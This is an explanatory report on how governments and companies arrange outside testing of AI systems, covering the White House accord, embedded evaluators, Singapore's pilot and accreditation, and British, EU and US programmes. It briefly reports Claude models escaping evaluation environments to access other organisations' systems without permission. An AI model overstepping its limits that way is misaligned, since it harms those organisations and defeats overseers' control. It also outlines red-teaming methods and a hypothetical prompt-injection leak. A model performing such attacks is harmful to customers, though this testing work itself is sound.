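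Readers usually can't settle the matter from a system card, because it may say little about how the company obtained its results. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit AI research organisation, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now". An outsider can repeat a test on a released model if the questions are public, but can't repeat a review of the evidence that gives in-house testers their advantage, such as internal logs or a version that no longer exists.

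A maker's own declaration may be enough for a shop's chatbot, but it is a poor fit for frontier models, which can do damage before there is a product to withdraw, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

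### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after several companies had disclosed such incidents, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The accord starts from the in-house view, holding that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It then sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

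1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. The accord has no legal force, though its text says it may later make sense to turn the four steps into law. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

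The auditor's task is also narrow. Under the accord, the auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what those controls are meant to do. An auditor could therefore truthfully confirm that a weak control was working as designed.

Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber's team that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

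### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The two leading developers had already promised more than the accord asks for. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with ongoing access like an employee's. These evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

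The table shows the main arrangements since then. It is based on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
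| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Initially covers only that run |
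| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the original promise. Six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

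The agreements OpenAI signed in November are short pilots. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models if their evaluation requires it. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but it can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge, because none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

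The remaining dispute is largely about who sets these terms. Reuters reports that in early October OpenAI and Anthropic were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic then became more flexible. OpenAI says it does not seek the right to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic still reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before, and both companies choose their own evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement would change this. Amodei has moved in the same direction, proposing in November that frontier AI legislation cover testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

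## The case for a private testing market, and how Singapore builds one

The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI test a few frontier models. Far more organisations build applications on those models, and a hospital or hotel chain seldom employs anyone who knows how to attack its chatbot to find weaknesses. Supporters of a private market want specialist firms to sell this kind of testing and governments to help those firms get started. Singapore has been doing this since early 2025.

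### Why a market, and why it needs help

The case for a private testing market begins with the amount of work testing requires. PRISM Eval, a testing firm in Paris, spent about 50 hours on one chatbot for Singapore's Changi Airport, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025). Suppose a country has 10,000 such applications, and each needs a new test every three months because its model or its documents have changed. At 50 hours a test, the work would take 2 million hours a year, or more than 1,100 people working full-time.

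The variety of the work is a better argument for private testers than the number of inspectors needed, since a government could in principle hire that many itself. Testers in Singapore's programmes have had to judge summaries of colonoscopy reports, answers to legal research questions and conversations in Thai typed with Roman letters. A single institute would struggle to build expertise in all these fields, while private firms can each specialise in a few.

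Buyers in such a market can't easily judge what they are buying. A company hires a tester because it lacks the expertise to examine its own system, so it also can't tell whether the tester did a good job. A clean report may mean that the chatbot is sound, or that the tester ran only some stock prompts. If the two reports look alike, customers will tend to choose the cheaper one, and careful firms will lose business.

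Md Nur's *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them* quotes Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, as saying that customers ask, "who can I trust as a tester?" Seah Hee Chuan, chief executive of the testing firm Knovel Engineering, told The Straits Times that many organisations claim rigorous methods, but that the depth and breadth of these methods vary.

A single firm can do little about this. Customers have no reason to believe its own claim to be competent, and it has little reason to publish a good test method, which is expensive to develop and easy for rivals to copy. A public body can publish methods for everyone and vouch for firms without competing with them.

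Private organisations can do part of this job. CREST, a membership body for cybersecurity firms, now accredits firms that test the security of AI systems. Its chief executive, Nick Benson, says in IoT Insider that offering this testing and "demonstrating the ability to deliver it effectively are two different things". So even if testing firms need a credential, the state may not have to issue it. The case for a public body is stronger for other kinds of help, such as persuading a public hospital to let an unknown firm test its software.

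### What a new laboratory needs

The table lists what a few engineers who are good at breaking chatbots still need before they have a business, and how a public body could help.

| Need | Why a new firm may lack it | Public support that could help |
|---|---|---|
| A tested method | It takes real systems to find out whether a method works | Published guides, free testing software, shared test data |
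| Skilled staff | Few people understand both AI testing and the client's field | Training, and access to experts in public hospitals and agencies |
| First customers | Clients prefer a firm with a record | Introductions, subsidised tests, contracts from public agencies |
| Access to systems | Clients worry about leaks and disruption | Standard contracts and closed test environments |
| Computing power | Large tests involve many runs of a model | Credits, or time on public computers |
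| Proof of competence | Customers can't judge the work themselves | Accreditation and proficiency testing |
| Insurance | Insurers have few past claims to base a price on | Model terms for liability, or a public share of early losses |

Singapore mainly helps testing firms with methods, customers and proof of competence. Computing power may matter less for testing applications than for testing frontier models. In a 2025 hospital test, the cost of running language models was minimal compared with about 30 hours of staff time. Insurance is a clearer gap, since neither the matching programme's rules nor the published accreditation criteria mention it.

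Singapore also began with a difficult kind of assurance, technical tests of working software, and left organisational processes aside. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that studies the gap between countries in AI assurance, recommends giving priority to high-impact uses and to "low-hanging fruit" such as the assurance of organisations.

### The 2025 pilot

AI Verify Foundation and its parent agency, IMDA, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, they wanted to collect norms for testing, lay the foundations of a viable assurance market and guide the development of testing software. They already had accreditation in mind as a later step.

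The pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications with 16 testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and the applications from ten industries. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and its tester had to be an outside organisation. The pairs had to test the whole application, not just the language model inside it. The testing took place between March and May 2025, according to AI Verify Foundation's *News*. Twelve of the applications served an organisation's own staff and five served outsiders.

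Changi Airport's operator used two testers for AskMax, a chatbot that answers questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. PRISM Eval looked for harmful content in six categories, including hate and illegal activities. Its software sent about 27,000 hostile prompts and refined them based on the chatbot's answers. A language model scored each answer from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and any score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack.

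Guardrails AI, a San Francisco firm, imitated ordinary customers instead. It ran about 100 conversations on each topic and looked for invented facts, toxic language and refusals to answer reasonable questions. An automatic judge checked the claims in each answer against the airport's documents. The firm had to adjust its judges three or four times before they matched the criteria it had discussed with the airport.

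Much of the effort went into preparation. The airport's staff and PRISM Eval each spent about 50 hours on PRISM Eval's test, and the chatbot's developer needed about a week to connect the chatbot to the testing software. PRISM Eval then upgraded its platform midway through the pilot, so the team had to change its scripts.

PRISM Eval could measure the average number of steps needed to get a bad answer, but no accepted threshold exists for a public chatbot, so nobody could say how many steps were enough. The firm compared AskMax with plain language models, but this comparison is weak because AskMax adds filters and a store of airport information. The airport also could not use one tester to check the other, because they looked mostly for different faults.

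AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes the second example, the colonoscopy application that Changi General Hospital built to extract key facts from doctors' reports and recommend follow-up according to American guidelines. The consulting company SoftServe tested it on about 100 anonymised reports for which specialists had supplied the correct answers. Ordinary program code, not a language model, compared eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, with the specialists' answers and then checked the final recommendation.

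The application sometimes got a fact wrong but still gave the right recommendation, because several findings can lead to the same advice. Testing only the recommendations would have missed these errors, and the same mistake in another patient's report could change the advice. SoftServe also found that extracting the facts one at a time seemed much more accurate than extracting them all with one prompt.

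The case study acknowledges that 100 reports are too few to capture the variety of such documents. The hospital and SoftServe have kept the accuracy figures confidential, so outsiders can learn from their method but can't tell how accurate the application was.

Across the pilot, ready-made question sets were rarely useful, except for checking content safety in applications open to outsiders. Most pairs made test data for the particular use, and they relied mainly on people or language models to mark the answers. AI Verify Foundation drew four recommendations from this experience:

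1. Choose the risks to test according to how the organisation will use the application.
2. Expect to create new test data.
3. Examine the steps inside the application as well as its output.
4. Check language models that act as judges against human judgement.

These lessons are about how to test, and the summary does not say how many faults the testers found. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* collects the testers' own requests. They wanted accreditation for testing firms and standards that would give the same outcome when two testers examine the same system. Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval complained that testing technology is costly and complex for organisations without much AI expertise or a large security budget.

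### From pilot to sandbox

The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The sandbox matches AI deployers with testers under agreed rules. It does not provide a closed computer environment, so each pair has to run the tests on the deployer's or the tester's own systems.

AI Verify Foundation assesses each application to join and introduces deployers to suitable testers. The deployer and tester decide whether to work together and on what commercial terms. They then have three months to finish the test and write a case study, which the foundation publishes.

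AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) sets out the other terms. The case study describes the method, the difficulties and the effort involved, but the tester and deployer keep the results private unless they ask to share them. Regulators may observe unless a participant objects, and nobody receives a certificate. IMDA and the foundation charge nothing for introductions or guidance. Testers may charge the deployer, particularly if they have already done a free test in the programme. In 2025 the organisers were working towards paying part of that fee, on conditions that included testing in Singapore.

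An application also has to add something new to what IMDA knows, such as a type of system or an industry that the pilot did not cover. This rule makes sense for an agency writing guidance, but it limits the sandbox as a source of customers, because a tester that has become good at shop chatbots can't expect it to supply many more shops.

AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) reports that the pilot and the sandbox had together covered 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. The 13 newest included a chatbot that gives emotional support to children and a voice program that medical students use to practise talking to patients. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists three deployers from the pilot that returned with another application: Changi General Hospital, the chatbot supplier Fourtitude and the technology company NCS.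 All three had a different tester the second time. Their return is modest evidence that deployers find the tests worth their time.

IMDA used the experience to develop and publish testing methods. In May 2025 it announced a draft Starter Kit covering four risks (*Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications*, 2025), and the final version covers five. Singapore's proposed international standard also draws on the sandbox. Enterprise Singapore expects the standard to make test results easier to reproduce and compare, as the pilot's testers had asked.

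### The AI Tester Accreditation Programme

Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) on 18 May 2026, and AI Verify Foundation, which runs the scheme itself, launched it on 14 October. The scheme is open to firms that test generative AI applications as a service, so a company that only sells testing software does not qualify. The table gives the criteria in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*.

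| Area | What the foundation assesses |
|---|---|
| Technical competence | Whether the firm can carry out the particular tests it offers, judged against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit |
| Good standing | A relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore |
| Finances | Whether the firm is financially sustainable |
| Operations | Whether it is ready to take on work and has the capacity |
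| Business scope | Whether its real capabilities match what it declares |

Applicants pay no fees, because the foundation wants to keep the barrier low for capable firms. Accredited firms may also be introduced to organisations that are looking for a tester. Accreditation lasts 12 months, and Lianhe Zaobao reports that the period is short to keep the standards up to date with AI. By contrast, OSHA's scheme for electrical laboratories in the United States grants recognition for five years, and the laboratory pays the full cost.

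AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AIDX and Knovel are local companies, and PwC is part of a multinational accounting firm. All five had taken part in the 2025 pilot. Judging by the compendium, they ran or helped run 18 of the 30 tests in the pilot and the sandbox.

IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said at the launch that the scheme recognises firms only for specific competencies. The foundation warns customers that accreditation does not guarantee or certify that a system the firm has tested is completely safe, and that customers remain responsible for deciding which risks to accept. It adds that a test covers a defined set of risks at one point in time, and does not cover later changes, newly emerging risks, differences in how the customer deploys the system,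 or problems that arise from connecting it to other companies' software.

AI TAP also differs from traditional accreditation. Singapore's national accreditation body, the Singapore Accreditation Council, does not run it. The council started a separate programme for the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 in February 2025, according to its *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025). The published criteria for AI TAP refer to IMDA's own guide and do not mention ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. A firm therefore can't assume that accreditation bodies abroad will recognise its AI TAP accreditation.

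### A new firm's path through the system

Imagine that four engineers leave a bank's security team to found a laboratory in Singapore. They test customer-service chatbots for data leakage and resistance to hostile prompts. They would like to test agents too, but they leave them out for now because the foundation will compare the laboratory's claims with what it can do. They build their method on the Starter Kit and Project Moonshot, the foundation's free testing software, and add their own prompts in Malay and Tamil.

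They lack a track record. They apply to the sandbox, show that they know how to design and scale a test, and meet an insurer that is about to launch a multilingual claims chatbot. The insurer has never heard of them, so they offer the first test free. If the test takes 50 hours, as PRISM Eval's work at the airport did, it will use a little more than a week of one engineer's time.

They discover that an instruction hidden in an uploaded document makes the chatbot reveal another customer's claim, and the insurer repairs the fault. The two companies' case study describes the method and the hours but leaves out the discovery because the results are confidential. The new firm has gained experience and a published example, but it can't advertise its best work unless the insurer agrees.

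The engineers then apply for accreditation with their test records, accounts and staffing plans. Suppose the foundation is satisfied with their work on hostile prompts but finds that their leakage test covers too few kinds of personal data. The engineers could improve the leakage test, but they choose to seek accreditation for hostile prompts alone, and the foundation introduces them to a retailer.

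Some months later the retailer asks them to test an agent that issues refunds. They may accept the job, but they must not present it as accredited work. After a year they apply for renewal and must show they are still competent. The foundation may have updated its criteria by then, so methods that passed the first time may no longer be good enough. Even without a fee, an annual assessment is a real burden for four people with paying clients.

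### How well the model holds up

Five firms are very few for a market that is supposed to offer more capacity than a public institute. Ng is encouraging more experienced testers to apply, and free applications should help. Advai, Ernst & Young and Asenion had shown interest before the launch, so the list may grow. The list could also be short because the foundation applies its criteria strictly. All five firms were already testing AI in early 2025, and one belongs to a global accounting network. Singapore has therefore shown that a public body can bring existing testers customers and a credential, but not yet that this help leads people to found new laboratories.

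The foundation also has roles that could conflict. It promotes the testing industry, finds customers for it and decides which firms are competent, using a guide written by its parent agency. Some testing firms are members, including Advai, which is quoted in AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say*. Its premier members include Google and Aicadium, an AI company set up by the state investor Temasek. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, Aicadium says it is committed to developing "third party AI test lab capabilities", which it considers an essential part of the AI ecosystem.

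None of this shows that the foundation has favoured anyone. It earns no fees from accreditation, so it has no direct financial reason to pass weak applicants. But it wants the market to grow, and a long list of accredited firms would look like success. The foundation's answer is that it holds applicants to a "meaningful and practical bar", with clear documentation and regular renewal (GovInsider, *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*, 2026). That helps, but the foundation still sets the bar and judges who has cleared it. It would be more convincing if the Singapore Accreditation Council assessed the testers while the foundation continued to promote them.

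Another difficulty is that Singapore doesn't require companies to buy tests. A company can skip outside testing, or commission a test and not disclose a bad result. OSHA's laboratories, by contrast, have customers because in many cases employers may use only approved equipment. Teo responds with the economic argument that a trusted AI ecosystem "may ultimately become more attractive than a purely fast-moving one", and Biometric Update reports growing demand for independent testing.

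Her argument is most convincing where the company that pays for the test would also suffer from the fault. A hospital has good reason to find out whether its software misreads reports. An employer has less reason to find out whether its recruitment tool rejects good applicants because of their names, since the applicants bear most of the harm and may never learn of it. Voluntary demand for tests of faults like that will probably be too low. Singapore's regulators can use what they observe in the sandbox to shape their requirements for AI testing, so some of these tests may later become compulsory.

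## How Britain and other governments fund and equip private testers

The British government published its plan for a private testing market in September 2025, two months after Singapore opened its sandbox. Singapore went on to accredit firms, while Britain chose to start with the people who work in them. Britain has committed most of its funding to a measurement institute.

### The market as the government counted it

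According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), Britain's AI assurance market has more than 524 companies. In 2024 they produced about £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is their sales minus what they spent on other firms' goods and services. BCS, the professional body for computing, puts employment at around 12,500 people.

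Laboratories account for only part of these figures. Feryal Clark, then a junior minister for AI, wrote in the foreword that third-party firms make up a relatively small share of the market and face many barriers.

The department thinks the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to wider use of AI. Reaching that figure would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, an earlier government report projected about £6.5 billion for the same year, which would require growth of about 18% a year. The two projections differ by a factor of almost three, so a new laboratory cannot safely base its business plan on either.

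### Four obstacles

The department consulted assurance firms, other companies, regulators and quality assurance specialists. British technology trade association techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap* (2025) describes the four obstacles the department identified.

One is quality. As in Singapore, customers can't tell which testers are good.

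Another is skills, because an assurance firm needs people who understand machine learning as well as law, ethics, governance and standards. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, worked with the government to study the skills of AI auditors and found that auditors have to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Practical courses are scarce and expensive, so firms train these people themselves, which is a heavy cost for a laboratory with four employees.

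Testers also have trouble getting information from clients. A client may hold documents back to protect trade secrets, because it worries that sharing too much will weaken its security, or because it doesn't realise that its system is risky. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that without clear guidance, companies may err on the side of withholding information.

How much access a tester needs depends on the job. A laboratory can measure how often a bank's chatbot is wrong with little more than the chatbot and the bank's documents, but it may need the search system, the instructions and the record of recent changes to find out why. The bank may be unable to supply the model's parameters because another company owns them. The department has suggested secure environments for evaluation, the transparency standard IEEE 7001:2021 and guidelines on what clients should share.

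The last obstacle is the difficulty of developing new tests for new AI abilities. Testing firms know less than developers about which abilities are coming, and they have little commercial reason to invest in tests that nobody is asking for yet. The government had some experience of funding such work through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which awarded a little over £500,000 in 2024 for ways to audit bias.

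### Certifying people, processes or firms

The department compared three ways to help customers recognise a good tester. The table draws on *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales.

| Option | What an assessor would examine | Advantages | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | One person's knowledge, skills and experience | Firms can show customers their staff's credentials, and newcomers get a career path | Training providers would have to enter the market, and AI may outrun the syllabus |
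| Process certification | One procedure, such as a bias audit or a performance test | It would quickly make work more consistent, and international standards could open foreign markets | Cost and delay may shut out small firms, and fixed requirements may soon be out of date |
| Accreditation by UKAS | An organisation's competence, impartiality and consistency | Firms get a recognised mark of credibility | Few suitable technical standards exist yet |

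The worry about small firms comes from experience in cybersecurity, where the time and money needed to get products and processes certified had been a barrier for many companies.

The department chose to start with the profession because, according to the law firm Wiggin (2025), it considered the market too young to "develop generalisable requirements to certify organisations". It also thought a regulated professional body might be premature, so the work begins with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills an assurer needs. Certification of individuals would follow, probably for AI auditors first, because auditing is relatively mature.

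This reasoning is sound against declaring a whole firm good at AI assurance, but less persuasive against accrediting a firm for one kind of test, which is how laboratory accreditation normally works. Singapore did roughly that 13 months later, but only after writing a guide to judge the firms against. Britain could have started by writing its own test methods.

Certifying individuals also leaves much of a laboratory's work unexamined. A certified tester may work for a firm that reuses old prompts or keeps poor records. If a firm's only certified employee leaves, it loses the credential. On the other hand, two people starting a laboratory could earn certificates before they had any past work to show an accreditation body. Beginning with auditors will probably help firms that review companies' records sooner than firms that test chatbots by attacking them.

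UKAS has been preparing to accredit bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. This helps the certifiers of management systems, but customers can't use it to find a laboratory that can test a chatbot.

### The consortium and the missing register

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* reports that BCS leads it and the technologist Emma McGuigan chairs it. Its other core members include UKAS, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI and data affect society.

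BSI, which sells AI assessments, is also a core member, so it is helping to decide what skills its competitors' staff should have. None of the core members is a specialist AI testing firm. Companies take part through an advisory group led by techUK, but this does not give them the same status as BSI.

The consortium has a year to produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics, a process for registering people who follow it, and a statement of the information that different kinds of assurance require. It will also make recommendations on data standards, working with other countries' rules, and the future of the profession. The statement of information could help laboratories soonest, since a new firm could attach it to a contract instead of negotiating over each document.

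Nobody can join a professional register yet. BCS describes one only as "a likely mechanism" for showing who follows the code. A register would help enforce the voluntary code, which has little force alone, because its keeper could strike off members who break the rules. According to techUK's *One year on* (2026), work on the code, the skills framework and the information requirements was under way in September 2026, but the sector still had no agreed framework and no professional body to uphold standards.

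### Where the £11 million went

In the roadmap, the government also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) lists the fund's purposes as research, pilot projects, prototypes and new methods, with a focus on highly capable AI systems. The government planned to open the first round of applications in spring 2026.

In January 2026 the government announced the Centre for AI Measurement, which NPL runs with £10.5 million of public money. That money comes out of the £11 million fund, according to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*. Unless the government adds more, about £500,000 remains for everything else, roughly the amount the Fairness Innovation Challenge gave out.

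In September techUK still described the fund as opening for applications, and neither techUK nor the OECD reports that it has awarded a grant to a private tester. Laboratories that read the roadmap as a promise of £11 million in grants may be disappointed. They may still benefit from the Centre, but only indirectly.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology awarded the contract to NPL's management company without a competition. Its contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), states that for technical reasons there was no reasonable alternative. The contract runs from April 2026 to March 2030, which works out at about £2.6 million a year for the Centre.

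NPL has four tasks under the contract:

1. Set up a centre that speeds up the creation of tools for testing AI.
2. Research good practice and performance measures, especially for highly capable systems.
3. Help companies develop and check new assurance products and services.
4. Share knowledge among assurance firms, measurement scientists and foreign partners.

NPL's modest performance targets require at least three research outputs a year and participation in at least three joint projects or industry events, along with a few other events and training sessions. None of the targets is based on how many laboratories NPL has helped or how many tools have reached customers, so NPL could meet them all without changing the number of testing firms in Britain.

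The Centre for AI Measurement officially launched on 10 November 2026. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* promised guests information about "future funding and support opportunities", so the Centre may pass some of its money on to firms. The Centre is too new to have results showing whether private testers benefit.

### What a measurement institute can give that a grant cannot

A laboratory with a grant for engineers and computing time still needs ways to check whether its results are right and whether another laboratory would get the same ones. Metrologists, who study measurement, work on these questions. NPL, Britain's national metrology institute, plans to develop ways of defining what a test measures and of calculating how uncertain the result is.

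The definition can make a large difference. Suppose two laboratories give the same 300 questions to the same chatbot. Its answers contain 1,500 factual claims, of which 30, spread over 18 answers, are false. One laboratory reports an error rate of 2%, because 30 of 1,500 claims are false. The other reports 6%, because 18 of 300 answers contain a false claim. Both have counted correctly, but a customer comparing the reports would think that they described two chatbots, one with three times the error rate of the other. A shared protocol that specifies what to count would prevent this.

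An institute could also give laboratories a reference set, a collection of answers that experts have already marked. For example, a set might contain 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A laboratory runs its automatic judge on the whole set, and the judge catches 80 of the wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 45 of the 900 good ones. Its detection rate is 80% and its false alarm rate is 5%.

The laboratory can then correct its later results:

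estimated true error rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the judge rejects 8% of a client's answers, the estimated error rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. Without the reference set, the laboratory would have reported twice the likely error rate. The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at about the same rates on the client's answers as it did on the reference set, so a reference set of banking answers may be no use for testing a medical chatbot. The 5% and 80% rates are also estimates, and the laboratory has to include their uncertainty in its confidence interval.

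A small firm could build such a set, but the experts' time would be expensive, and competitors would have little reason to trust it. An institute can spread the cost over many laboratories and also use the set for proficiency testing. NPL seems to be working on shared methods of this sort, judging by the titles of two talks at the launch, one on turning frameworks into protocols and the other on using protocols in practice.

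NPL also intends to help companies develop and pilot their own testing tools. This could keep a new laboratory from selling a method that doesn't work, but the laboratory would still have to find customers.

### A regulator brings a tester to the banks

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, has helped one testing company with that problem. Its AI Live Testing programme is for firms ready to use AI with real customers or in real markets. A separate scheme, the Supercharged Sandbox, is for those still experimenting. Ed Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's advanced analytics and data science unit, writes about moving firms on from "POC paralysis", in which a proof of concept never becomes a product.

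The FCA provides regulatory support and oversight, and its technical partner, the London firm Advai, advises participants on managing risks and monitoring AI in use. The first group began in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and the insurer Homeprotect. A second group of eight began testing in April 2026 and includes Barclays, Experian and UBS. FCA (2026) lists 15 places across the two groups, with Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, in both.

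The second group is testing applications that help customers make investment decisions, explain credit scores, detect money laundering and check customers' identities. Some firms are testing agents that make payments. These are harder cases than a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, because a mistake can cost a customer money or wrongly mark them as a suspect.

The regulator's choice of a small testing firm gives it a strong reference with large banks, which hesitate to let small outside companies examine their systems. Working with 14 financial companies will also teach Advai much more about how they use AI, and it can use that knowledge to improve its tools. The banks get to discuss their plans with the FCA before a wider release.

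But the FCA has created these opportunities for only one tester. Advai was founded in 2020 and had worked in defence, so it already had customers. A younger rival that wants to sell tests to Barclays now has to compete with a company the regulator has already introduced. Singapore's programmes spread their tests over more firms, and the FCA could do the same by appointing several technical partners for a future group.

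The regulator's presence may also make participants more careful about what they reveal. A bank that finds a serious fault in private can fix it before telling anyone, but in AI Live Testing, the regulator that can fine the bank is involved. In Singapore's sandbox, participants can object to regulators observing.

The FCA has said it will avoid additional regulations for AI and rely on its existing rules, so firms that finish the programme have no new duty to keep buying outside tests. Testing in the second group is due to finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, there is no public evidence on whether Advai found faults that the firms' own teams had missed. It would also be useful to know how many participants later hired a tester without the FCA's help.

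### Public contracts

The government could also become a customer. ITPro's *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services* describes a £100 million scheme that pays smaller British AI companies in advance, because they often lack the cash and track record to compete for public contracts. The companies keep the intellectual property they create. One of the first four challenges, run with the National Cyber Security Centre, is for technology that helps organisations manage the risks of AI agents. A laboratory with a good way of testing agents might qualify, but the scheme also covers many other areas, including health services and defence.

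Ordinary purchasing may matter more in the long run. techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* says that most operators of essential services such as energy and water buy their AI instead of building it. They could ask for evidence of testing before they sign a contract. techUK also wants suppliers to reuse that evidence with several buyers to save money. Reuse would leave laboratories with fewer tests to sell, and it has a technical limit. Every buyer may learn something from a test of a model, but a water company will learn little from a test of another company's application if the two applications use different documents and connections.

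### The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities

The European Union has put more money into places where companies can test their products. The European Commission and participating countries share the cost of the Testing and Experimentation Facilities, which are networks of research institutes, universities, companies, and test sites. Four started work in January 2023, with combined budgets of more than €220 million over five years. They cover farming and food, healthcare, manufacturing, and cities.

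Their customers are mainly companies with an AI or robotics product that works in the laboratory but has not yet been proven in real conditions. The maker of a weeding robot can try it in a field, and the maker of medical software can get help testing it with clinical data. The facilities charge for these services, but public subsidies can lower the price for small and medium-sized companies. The discount depends on the service, the provider and the EU's rules on state aid.

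This help differs from Britain's because the facilities support the companies that make AI products and do much of the testing themselves. A private laboratory can gain by joining one of the networks, or by using a hospital or factory site to try out a new test method. If it stays outside, it may have to compete with a subsidised service. That risk is smallest where the facility offers something no small laboratory could afford, such as a working production line, and greatest for software tests that a private firm could run on rented computers.

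## How the United States has worked with private testing laboratories

In February 2025, the US government chose one company, Scale AI, to help it test AI models. By then, federal health officials had spent more than a year supporting a plan by hospitals and technology companies for a national network of testing laboratories. Neither effort has produced the service its supporters announced. In July 2026, NIST instead opened a testbed to anyone who accepts its rules.

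### The agreement with Scale AI

Scale AI is a San Francisco company that mainly supplies AI training data. It became the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on behalf of the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Until then, the institute's voluntary testing had covered only large developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the agreement, Scale and the institute would write tests together, and Scale would run them for developers of any size.

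In its announcement, Scale AI promised that a developer could test a model once and choose to share the results with a network of AI safety institutes in ten countries. This would spare a small company from arranging a separate test with each institute. Scale compared the tests to college-readiness exams and suggested they could cover mathematics, reasoning and coding.

Scale also argued that the government should create benchmarks and leave the technical work to independent companies. Otherwise, it wrote, governments would have to build expensive testing facilities that would probably not keep up with demand. Scale has an interest in this arrangement, but its argument is plausible for the thousands of applications that companies build on AI models. The argument is less convincing for frontier models, because only a few companies make them and the institute was already testing some of them.

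### What a cooperative research agreement involves

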